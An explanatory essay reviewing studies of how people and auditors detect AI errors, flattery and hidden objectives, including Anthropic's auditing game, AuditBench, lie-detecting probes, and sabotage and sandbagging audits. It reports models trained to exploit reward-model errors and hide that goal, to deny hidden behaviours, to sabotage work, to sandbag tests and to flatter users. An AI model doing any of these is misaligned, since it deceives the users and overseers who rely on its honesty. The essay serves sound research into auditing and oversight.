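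### Wrong advice with a good explanation

When an AI system explains its advice, the user has to judge both the advice and the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants saw a student's grades and background and made a prediction. They then saw the AI's suggestion, which was wrong about a quarter of the time, and could change their answer. Some participants received no explanation. Others saw which facts had most influenced the suggestion, either highlighted in the table, shown in a bar chart or described in text.

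When participants were initially right and the AI was wrong, those with prior experience of AI switched to the wrong answer in 32.3% of cases, compared with 40.2% for those without. But experienced participants also accepted good advice less often, switching in 47.1% of cases when they were initially wrong and the AI was right, compared with 51.0% for the others. If rejecting the AI's suggestion counts as an alarm, d′ is about 0.39 for the experienced group and 0.27 for the inexperienced group, and the experienced group has the lower criterion. Experience was thus associated with more scepticism and perhaps slightly better discrimination, though both groups discriminated poorly.

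The form of the explanation made a bigger difference than these averages suggest. Written explanations led inexperienced participants to adopt the wrong answer 73.3% of the time, almost as often as the right one (76.7%), but misled experienced participants only 36.9% of the time. Bar charts misled experienced participants most. With a bar chart, they followed wrong advice 59.0% of the time and correct advice 53.0% of the time. People used to AI may have learned to distrust fluent prose but not charts, which look more like direct measurements of the system's internals, though Spillner and colleagues did not test this.

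The researchers' analysis was exploratory, and they did not run significance tests on most of these comparisons. They did find that experience significantly weakened the power of written explanations to change people's minds, which supports the general picture. Participants reported their own experience with a yes-or-no answer. Many also barely read the explanations, and 87% of those who saw an instruction hidden in one failed to follow it. The AI was mistaken rather than deceptive, so the study is about catching errors.

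*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports an experiment in which a language model wrote explanations meant to mislead people about answers to multiple-choice questions, using techniques such as citing authorities or flattering the reader. Each of 205 participants saw 30 wrong answers and 10 correct ones, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 7. The researchers also asked participants how familiar they were with AI. The table shows the number of ratings at each level of familiarity and an estimate of how many people gave them.

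| Familiarity with AI | Ratings | People (estimate) | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 38 | 1 | 4.68 | 4.60 | +0.08 |
| Slightly | 609 | 17 | 4.31 | 4.97 | −0.66 |
| Moderately | 3,822 | 104 | 4.44 | 4.79 | −0.35 |
| Very | 2,883 | 78 | 4.46 | 4.81 | −0.35 |
| Expert | 187 | 5 | 4.17 | 4.59 | −0.42 |

The researchers write that AI expertise fosters more critical evaluation, and experts did trust wrong answers least. But they also trusted correct answers less than every other group except the least familiar one, which had about one person and gave nearly the same ratings. Detection depends on the difference between trust in correct answers and trust in wrong ones, and this difference was largest among people who were only slightly familiar with AI. Divided by the spread of the ratings, which makes it comparable to d′,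 the difference is about 0.4 for that group and about 0.2 for each of the three groups above it. The study had perhaps five experts, too few to establish much about them, but the large middle groups show no sign that discrimination improves with familiarity.

### Knowing the subject

Knowing the subject of a question seems to have helped more than knowing about AI. Fan, Zhang and Yuan asked participants why they trusted or distrusted each answer. When participants said they had relied on the explanation, they trusted correct and wrong answers almost equally, with averages of 4.59 and 4.53. When they relied on what they already knew, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47. People presumably relied on their own knowledge where they had some, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone could do better by ignoring explanations. On the hardest questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more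 than correct ones.

Formal education was also associated with better discrimination. The difference in trust was 0.59 points for people with a master's degree and 0.19 for those with some college education or an associate degree. Education may be a proxy for age, or for subject knowledge, since the questions came from academic fields.

A smaller experiment kept participants' subject knowledge to a minimum. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them couldn't solve. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether the AI's answer was right, and half of the answers were wrong. The table gives the share of answers that participants accepted and the d′ calculated from those shares.

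| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw an AI's reasoning trace accepted more correct answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. People who saw arguments on both sides could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as those who saw the trace, but were more inclined to reject answers. These results don't quite support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade without informing, and that only arguments on both sides improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each condition had only 25 people, so even the larger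 differences are uncertain. They do suggest that what a judge sees can affect how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, even when their knowledge of AI stays the same.

### Who notices flattery

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, for sycophancy. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no such instructions. When given 1,591 disputes from each side, the strongly sycophantic version told both parties they were not at fault 62.7% of the time, compared with 19.4% for the version told to put accuracy first. A user, however, normally sees only the verdict on their own side.

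Users who become suspicious have found ways to make the comparison themselves. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users noticed stock praise at the start of replies. Others rephrased a question to see whether the answer followed their tone, gave the same prompt to a competing chatbot, or pretended to be someone else. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed deliberately bad business ideas, and the model approved them all.

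Anyone with black-box access can use these methods. The user needs either a second answer for comparison or enough knowledge of a subject to plant a mistake in it. Some forum users traced the flattery to training on human ratings, but the researchers estimated that this explanation appeared in only about 0.05% of the discussion. Users who had never heard of it could run the same tests simply because the flattery irritated them.

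We can't tell from the forum how many users notice flattery, because those who never noticed it had no reason to post about it. Naveed and Fain's experiments included users who had not come forward to complain. In one, 200 people were each assigned one of the four versions and discussed topics such as the four-day week with it. On average, they rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They also found the accurate version less satisfying than any other, and trusted it less than the version without special instructions. Yet in a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up right 81.9% of the time and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

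These users did not knowingly choose falsehood over truth, since the topics were matters of opinion and gave them little chance to catch the sycophantic versions in an error. The accurate version may also have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of its tone from that of its disagreement. The users' ratings of respect, trust and satisfaction show that a user's approval is a poor sign that an assistant is being honest, but they don't show who recognised the flattery. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary version already flattered people a good deal.

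Some people recognise flattery and still want it. Some of the Reddit users defended GPT-4o, a model notorious for its flattery, and described its validation as support during trauma, isolation or depression. One, who worked in mental health, compared it favourably with empty praise. Using a rough count of emotional words, Noshin and colleagues found about as much positive feeling towards sycophancy and related behaviour (9.96% of discussions) as negative (9.46%). Other users had learned to skip the compliments, or wrote instructions asking the model to challenge them. Another abandoned a project after deciding that the model's encouragement had been insincere. These users had all noticed the flattery, so noticing it evidently doesn't determine how a person will respond.

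Neither study tests whether technical knowledge makes a difference. Naveed and Fain compared versions of the assistant, not users who understood it more or less well. Noshin and colleagues knew that the forum attracted people with and without technical backgrounds, but did not measure the posters' backgrounds. An engineer who knows why a model flatters may be quicker to spot flattery in someone else's conversation but may still enjoy it in their own.

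## How knowledge of the training data narrows an auditor's search

The participants in the persuasion studies knew, at most, how developers train language models in general. An auditor may also have facts about the particular model being investigated. The best evidence of how much such facts help comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, which Anthropic published in March 2025. In its auditing game, four teams looked for a defect that other researchers had planted in a model. Three teams could search the model's training data, and all three found the defect. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed after more than 70 hours of work.

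### A model trained to please its grader

The organisers started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They invented 52 errors and attributed them to reward models, the networks that score answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly favour recipes that contain chocolate, sentences that give a country's population in brackets, and health advice that doesn't suggest seeing a doctor. The organisers had a language model write documents presenting these errors as the findings of an Oxford study, and trained Haiku on the documents. They then rewarded Haiku for acting on 47 of the 52 errors.

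The model began to act on the other five as well. For instance, it ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. The only link between such a verse and chocolate in an omelette is that the documents described both as things reward models like. Marks and colleagues concluded that the model had become sycophantic towards the grader, with the general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even where users would not want it. When asked about its goals, the model generally did not disclose this one.

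### What the teams received

An information barrier separated the organisers from the teams, so the teams knew nothing about the model's objective or how the model had acquired it. The organisers asked them to act as auditors for a fictional company about to release the model. The teams would spend about a day looking for anything concerning. The organisers would then point out the odd verses, and the teams would have up to two more days to explain them and list other behaviours with the same cause. A correct report had to say that the model wrote the verses to exploit errors in reward models, and had to list more than 90% of the 52 errors.

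Teams 1, 2 and 3 received the model's weights, a one-sentence summary of the stages of training, and three sets of training data: 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text, about 70,000 example conversations from fine-tuning, and about 10,000 high-scoring conversations from reinforcement learning. They did not know that about one in 10,000 of the pretraining documents described the invented errors. Team 4, whose members came from outside Anthropic, had black-box access and no data. Its instructions left out the passage about the data, including the summary of training.

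| Team | Access to the model | Training data | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White-box | Yes | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | White-box | Yes | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | White-box, but used only as a black box | Yes | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Black-box | No | More than 70 | No |

The hours for the three successful teams are the time they took to find the documents about reward models. The rest of the audit was then easy, because they could read more of the documents or ask the model to list the errors.

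### Three routes to the same documents

Team 1 succeeded through the work of one researcher, who used a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's activations into features, and its user works out what a feature stands for by reading the training texts that activate it most. The researcher gave the model a sentence that echoed the instructions, "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors", and looked through almost 200 of the features it activated, one of which led to the documents.

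This researcher had started the day in a larger team, but was in New York and finished before most of the others, who were in California, had woken up. The organisers then split the team in two. The 1.5 hours are therefore the time of the fastest member of a group and may not be typical of auditors with these tools.

Everyone else from that group became team 2. They chatted with the model and listed its oddities, then used features to find more. They also wrote the first words of a reply and let the model continue, which sometimes made it reveal what it would normally withhold. When they later gave the model a list of the oddities, the eighth most active feature pointed to the documents.

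Team 3 had agreed not to use sparse autoencoders, and it never looked inside the model. Its members started replies for the model hundreds of times and noticed that the continuations kept mentioning reward models and an Oxford study. They planned to search the pretraining data for those terms, but first searched it for two people named in a reinforcement-learning conversation. One of the names, Carlos Mendoza, appeared in a document about the invented errors. The match was luck, since language models tend to reuse the same invented names, such as Emily and Sarah in machine-written articles. Marks and colleagues are confident that the planned search would have succeeded immediately.

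### What conversation could not settle

Team 4 came close at times. When its members asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, its answers averaged 8.5. But the team identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause.

One difficulty for the auditors without the training data was that they could not rule out that the developers had trained the model to do each odd thing separately. Chocolate in a recipe is about as likely under that explanation as under a single hidden objective, so a hundred more such recipes would not have helped them decide between the two. The other teams received training conversations, which contained no poems ending in a verse about the poem. If someone had trained the model to write such verses, the data should have included examples, so their absence is strong evidence that the habit came from somewhere else.

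The organisers had rewarded 47 of the 52 behaviours, so the mundane explanation was partly true for those. An auditor can therefore also use the training data to see which odd behaviours still need explaining.

An outsider could have tested which of the two explanations was right. When the organisers checked that their training had worked, they showed the model news articles about new, equally fictional errors of reward models, and it began to exploit those too. The model would also describe the Oxford study, including all 52 errors, to anyone who asked about it by name. Both tests need only black-box access, but an auditor would think of them only after coming to suspect reward models. Auditors without that suspicion had many other things to try, and some teams spent time looking for coded messages in the atomic numbers that the model kept inserting into its answers.

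### The arithmetic of a search

If a fraction p of the documents in a collection are telltale, an auditor who reads documents at random will need to read 1/p documents, on average, to find one. Here p was 1 in 10,000, so at one minute per document the search would take about 167 hours on average. In 70 hours, the auditor would read 4,200 documents and have a 34% chance of finding at least one telltale document (1 − 0.9999⁴²⁰⁰). Access to the data therefore helps little if the auditor can only read documents at random.

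Searching the pretraining data changes the fraction of telltale documents among those an auditor sees. After the auditing game, Marks and colleagues tried various search terms on the data and counted how many of the results were telltale.

| Search terms | Documents to read per find |
|---|---|
| None (random reading) | 10,000 |
| "movie" and "recommend" | More than 400 |
| "decimal place" and "number" | 47 |
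| "concerning behavior" | 27 |
| "reward hack" | 7 |
| "AI model" | 2 |

"Reward hacking" is the usual name for exploiting errors in how a model is scored. An auditor who thinks to search for it has to read about seven documents instead of 10,000, which takes seven minutes instead of a month of full-time reading. Searches for the symptoms worked less well. For example, the model often recommended movies for no reason, but an auditor who noticed this and searched for it would have had to read hundreds of documents about movies.

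General knowledge made little difference to people's performance in the Turing tests, but it may therefore help an auditor who also has the training data. An auditor who knows that models exploit flawed rewards has a reason to search for "reward hack" rather than "movie", the term that someone who has only catalogued oddities will try. The game doesn't prove this, because Marks and colleagues already knew the answer when they chose their search terms, and they say that a blind auditor might not have thought of the successful ones.

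Searching by meaning rather than by exact words required auditors to know less in advance. A search for "recommending popular movies" ranked a telltale document 32nd, and team 1's sentence about concerning behaviours ranked one 20th. Neither search used the model's internals. But searches about the odd verses, the behaviour that the organisers had planned to point out, failed. The researchers also used software to sort the documents into 1,000 groups and a language model to name each group. One name referred to biases in reward models. An auditor with no idea what to look for could have found it by reading the list, which is about ten times better than reading documents at random.

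These numbers would be much worse for a real model. The search for "reward hack" returned about six ordinary documents for each telltale one. If the same telltale documents were mixed into a collection with 1,000 times as much ordinary text, the search would return about 6,000 ordinary documents for each. Marks and colleagues think keyword searches are unlikely to be useful on real pretraining data.

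### Was it the data?

The most informative comparison is between teams 3 and 4. Both used the model only as a black box, so access to its internals can't explain why team 3 succeeded and team 4 failed. Effort can't explain it either, since team 4 worked seven times as long. Anthropic writes in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, that access to the training data "proved crucial". It also advises, with good reason, against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared.

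One limitation is the small number of teams. If the data had made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would have been a one-in-four chance that it was the team without the data. Since teams 1 and 2 began as a single team, one in three may be a fairer estimate.

The teams also differed in size, skill and background. Anthropic's researchers may have had a better sense of how a normal Claude model behaves, or of what sort of defect their colleagues would plant. Team 4's instructions lacked the summary of the training, which gave a small hint by mentioning "high-reward" outputs. The game's results therefore don't separate the effect of access to the data from the effects of working for Anthropic and of knowing the outline of the training.

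How the teams reached their answers is better evidence than the score. Every successful team found its answer in the documents, and the data would have reduced team 4's uncertainty about direct training. But team 3 had learned of the Oxford study from the model alone, and might have won without the data by asking the model about the study. I think the data made success much easier, but it may not have been necessary.

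A bigger problem is that the training data stated the secret outright. In a real model, an unwanted objective would probably emerge from many influences, none of which describes it. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic's staff searched the training data and found no single root cause. The planted documents may also have left unusually clear traces inside the model. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with planted behaviours, cites research in which simple tools could recover the training material of some models made with such documents.

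The game also measured diagnosis rather than detection, because the instructions implied that the organisers had planted something. No team was given a sound model that it could have wrongly condemned, so there is no false-alarm rate from which to calculate d′. The Anthropic teams had no reason to defend a model that their colleagues had made faulty on purpose, so their success doesn't show that insiders would be as quick to find faults in a product they hoped to release.

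### Telling auditors more

AI agents can play a game like this repeatedly, starting afresh each time, whereas human auditors know the answer after the first attempt. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published later in 2025, Anthropic researchers had such agents investigate the same model using chat, searches of the training data and tools for interpreting the model's internals. A single agent solved the game in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

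Searching the training data by meaning and using the interpretability tools were both key to winning. This supports the account of the human game, though the researchers had also used that game to develop the agents. The agents won only 13% of the time, so an auditor can have the right data and still usually fail. An agent that settles on a wrong idea early will search for the wrong thing.

Facts about a model are less useful if the auditor can only use them to ask better questions. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated the faulty model from a different base, Llama 3.3 70B, and had an automated interrogator try to make it confess. The finished model almost never did, even when the interrogator already knew the secret. An interrogator who knows about the chocolate can still get evidence without a confession by asking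 for recipes and counting how many include it. But that confirms a suspicion the auditor already has, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a game to test whether human teams could form such a suspicion.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that black-box audits of secretly loyal models detected nothing until the auditor knew whom the model favoured, and they detected little even then.

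In an easier game, a hint about the kind of defect was enough for the auditor to succeed. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher who does similar work before the company's real releases, had to identify which of five models were sabotaging the company's work. Three were, and they made no special effort to evade an audit. Bowman had two hours and about 2,100 transcripts from an automated auditor, and he classified all five models correctly. Someone guessing would do that once in 32 attempts, or once in ten if they knew that there were three saboteurs.

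Unlike the 2025 game, this one included sound models, so the auditor, Bowman, could have raised a false alarm. He put the chance of being a saboteur below 50% for each of the two sound models and above 97% for each saboteur. But every part of the audit used the hint, including the automated auditor, which scored transcripts for sabotage of Anthropic. Its overall scores and report still exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged damning transcripts from the other two, but these were obscured when it summarised them along with thousands of others. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Knowing what to look for evidently wasn't enough, and we can't tell how much the hint contributed to Bowman's success because there was no second auditor without it.

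## When access to a model's internals helps and when it distracts

Bowman identified all three saboteurs from transcripts, but those models made no special effort to evade an audit. A more capable deceiver might behave like an honest model whenever it might be observed. Smith and colleagues describe a common argument that only tools for reading a model's internals could expose such a deceiver. One researcher in Anthropic's auditing game used one of these tools, a sparse autoencoder, to find the hidden objective in 1.5 hours. Researchers have since tried such tools on many more models, with mixed results.

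### What the tools return

The activations for a single word are a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which nobody can read directly. The table describes four tools that turn them into something a judge can use.

| Tool | How it works | What the judge receives |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A second network learns to rebuild the activations from a few features at a time | A list of active features, with labels or example texts |
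| Probe | A classifier learns to separate activations recorded during honest and dishonest statements | A suspicion score |
| Steering | Software adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model writes | A changed answer to compare with the normal one |
| Activation oracle | A language model learns to answer questions about another model's activations | A description in words |

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) gives a small example of the first tool. The paper's model sorts news articles by topic and represents each word, or piece of a word, as 768 numbers. The autoencoder has 6,144 units and learns to reproduce those numbers with only eight units active at once. This limit tends to make each unit, called a feature, respond to one kind of content, such as sports statistics. Nobody decides in advance what the features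 will stand for, and some respond to texts with nothing obvious in common.

A feature with an obvious meaning may not explain a model's behaviour. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the small, old model GPT-2, found a clearly labelled feature that tracked the model's failures almost perfectly, but the explanation based on it failed in control experiments. The audit recommends starting controls when a feature looks this striking, because the feature may accompany the behaviour without causing it.

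### A lie and an honest denial in the same words

White-box access helps most when a judge cannot tell from the text whether a model is lying. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One had the goal and was lying, while the other was telling the truth. With the chain of thought removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could only have guessed. A probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials (a d′ of about 3.4).

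The researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, had trained their probes on roughly 153,000 transcripts, about half of which contained a statement that the model should have known was false. Focusing on false statements meant they did not have to establish the model's intentions, which Smith and colleagues consider difficult. It also meant that the probes were not trained to detect deception that uses only true statements, such as flattery that leaves out bad news.

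Hollinsworth and colleagues also used probes to monitor AI agents. Each agent had an ordinary task, and some also had instructions to carry out a hidden one. In one set of tests, the best probe gave a step from the hidden task a higher score than an innocent step 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. In another set, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

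These seemingly trivial differences matter more when false alarms have to be rare. With thresholds set so that each detector flagged 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the hidden-task steps than a text monitor built on the model Kimi K3. The probes were also much cheaper to run. However, the text monitors could not read the agents' reasoning, and commercial models that might have done better blocked many requests. The researchers also set the thresholds on the same data they used to measure performance, which is not possible with a new system.

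Earlier results were much worse. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 13 models that AISI had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They scored each detector by averaging the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, so guessing scores 0.50. Two established detectors, one of them a probe, scored 0.52 and 0.50, and a new probe scored 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage, because the researchers had used the chain of thought to confirm what the models believed. They also found that an error had inflated a well-known earlier result for a probe. After correction, that probe caught 73.2% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, rather than at least 96%.

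Hollinsworth and colleagues reused seven of AISI's models, added one of their own, and ranked lies above honest denials more than 90% of the time for five of the eight. More varied training data probably helped. The two studies also used different measures. AISI's score, unlike a ranking, depends on where the alarm threshold is set, so a probe may separate lies from honest denials well on an unfamiliar model and still score badly because its threshold is wrong.

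Two further results limit what the FAR.AI probes add. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This separated lies from honest denials about as well as the probe did, with a median of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%, and it needs only the model's output probabilities. The probe's performance also depended on context. One model steered customers towards a fictional cloud company, but only if its instructions identified them as business customers. When the instructions identified the customer as a free user, the probe flagged just 2% of the model's denials, no more than the share of honest answers it flagged, so an auditor who tested only that setting would have found nothing. Perhaps the model did not "believe" it had the goal in that setting.

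### Fifty-six models and one investigator

A good detector is useful to an auditor who already knows which statement to test. *AuditBench* examines the harder task of finding out what is wrong with a model. It trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. It taught each behaviour through either documents describing it or example conversations, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. This produced four models for each behaviour, or 56 in total.

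The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Models audited | Success | Success with chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
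| Text completion, with a helper model | All | 58.0% | 35.5% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | All | 53.2% | 35.5% |
| Starting the model's replies, with a helper model | All | 51.6% | 35.5% |
| White-box tools (average of five) | Taught by documents, weaker training against confession | 46.9% | 40.2% |
| White-box tools (average of five) | Taught by conversations, weaker training against confession | 34.4% | 33.5% |
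| Steering towards honesty | All | 22.3% | 35.5% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. In text completion, the target model continues raw text outside the chat format. In the second, it writes the next message as if it were the user, and in the third, it continues a reply that the investigator has begun. These techniques did better than chat only when a helper model produced many varied prompts for the target.

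White-box tools helped most with the models that were easiest to audit. Before the training against confession, models taught by documents admitted their behaviour in about 51% of tests, compared with 9% for those taught by conversations, according to a summary of *AuditBench*. On models with the stronger training against confession, white-box tools lowered the success rate by between three and four percentage points.

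The averages hide large differences between behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but also in 15 with either of two black-box tools. Another behaviour was giving researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise. No white-box tool helped the investigator find it. But when the target model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

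### Why accurate evidence led to wrong answers

Some tools that had revealed useful evidence when tested alone did not make the investigator more successful, partly because it hardly used them. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could write the start of the target's replies, it often chose words that the target would probably have used anyway.

Other tools distracted the investigator. Steering models towards honesty made many of them confess to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. Black-box evidence was also distracting. When the investigator could read summaries from an automated auditor, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it tested ideas taken from the summaries.

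The investigator also failed to see what the evidence meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which pointed towards this behaviour, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. An auditor who knew how often models cheat on coding tests might have made the connection, but *AuditBench* did not vary the investigator's knowledge.

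This suggests one way general knowledge and white-box access could work together, since evidence from the internals is of little use to someone who cannot think of a hypothesis it would support. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even at the time of the tests, might also do better. Because every target had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses were not penalised, *AuditBench* measures how well an auditor searches for hidden behaviours, but not how often the same tools would lead an auditor to report one in a model that has none.

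### Planted and natural behaviour

Faults that researchers plant may be easier to see in a model's internals than faults that arise on their own. A planted fault can leave ideas in the activations that nothing in the conversation explains, such as a secret word that nobody has mentioned. An auditor can then find the fault by looking for whatever seems out of place.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested white-box tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce in 26 of 30 answers. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently misled it.

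The researchers collected many such cases and gave the transcripts to another AI, which had to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. A sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and a tool that describes activations in prose all failed to improve its predictions. The tools changed its answers, but the misleading changes offset the helpful ones. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, without connecting them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the prose descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

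A judge of deception often needs that link. AISI looked for it in the Mythos 5 case by editing what the model read, which requires no access to activations. Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone who can run such an experiment doesn't need to predict its result. Their negative finding matters mostly for questions that no simple edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so.

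The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily tools can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the tools' success still varied greatly between training methods. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into an ordinary stage of training, which is closer to how a real fault might develop. A tool's high success rate on planted faults may therefore depend heavily on how the faults were planted.

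### Innocent models under suspicion

AISI and FAR.AI ran an auditing game in which auditors looked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. In a post summarising *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and Bloom report that the auditors had to classify five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three were sound, so the auditors could make false accusations.

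In the first phase, the auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, a sandbagger. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three innocent models and at 25% for the other sandbagger, which they called "the only model that should be deployed". In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models to see whether performance improved. They cleared one of the innocent models, which brought the total to two out of five, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

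The probes gave real evidence against the sandbagger that the auditors caught. But the organisers had also given some models odd habits unrelated to sandbagging, and one of these set off the probes on a model that was not sandbagging. Five models are far too few to estimate an error rate. Still, the false alarms show that auditors who expect to find something can interpret almost any oddity as a sign of it, a danger that *AuditBench* could not reveal.

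Fine-tuning produced better evidence. Training on a single worked example from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But fine-tuning sometimes improved innocent models too, so the auditors could not treat every improvement as proof of sandbagging. They also ran out of time to try it on every task, and missed a large improvement in the second sandbagger. Taylor and Bloom think fine-tuning might have been enough if the auditors had had more time and other methods had not already misled them.

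Changing a model's weights may therefore be more useful than reading its activations, at least for some kinds of deception. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that slight fine-tuning on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviours even if the auditor does not know what triggers them. Nobody has yet compared this method with other ways of auditing.

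### People who can see how a model works

Experiments with much simpler models show that people, too, can understand a system better and yet catch fewer of its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model multiplied each number describing an apartment by a fixed weight and added up the results. Everyone saw the same predicted price, but only some participants also saw the weights.

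The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a small one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The table shows how much less people corrected that price when they could see how the model worked. The differences are in standard deviations, converted roughly from the study's test statistics. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Experiment | What participants did or saw first | Reduction in correction |
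|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guessed what the model would predict | 0.19 |
| 2 | The same, with prices reduced to typical US levels | 0.34 |
| 3 | Gave their own price before learning of the model | 0.01 |
| 4 | Saw the model's prediction, with no warning | 0.37 |
| 4 | Saw the prediction and a warning that the apartment was unusual | 0.00 |

In the first two experiments, people who saw a model with only two factors were the best at guessing what it would predict, but this understanding did not help them notice that the apartment was odd. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers took up people's attention. Warning people about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the harm, which supports this explanation. Having people commit to their own price first may have worked similarly, but the third experiment differed from the others in several ways.

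Seeing a model's workings also helped little in a later study. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) had 1,511 people predict whether couples who had met at speed-dating events would want a second date. Showing them which factors drove the AI's predictions had no reliable effect on their trust in the AI and very little effect on their accuracy. Telling them the outcome after each prediction increased their trust but improved their accuracy very little. By contrast, feedback clearly helped people recognize machine-written text. There may be fewer dependable cues to learn when predicting second dates.

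Technical training does not necessarily make people more careful with numbers. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes a study in which people with and without a background in AI watched videos of three robots crossing a dangerous landscape. The robots acted identically but explained themselves differently. One displayed only unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each possible action was. Both groups put unwarranted faith in these numbers. People with a background in AI associated them with logical thinking and expected to be able to use them later, even if they did not understand them yet. They rated this robot as more intelligent, although they found it the hardest to understand. People without that background could not understand the numbers and took this as a sign of intelligence.

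Professionals can make similar mistakes with tools meant for them. Ehsan and Riedl cite *Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, which found that data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much. A tool's output may look like a measurement to them, much like the bar charts that misled experienced AI users.

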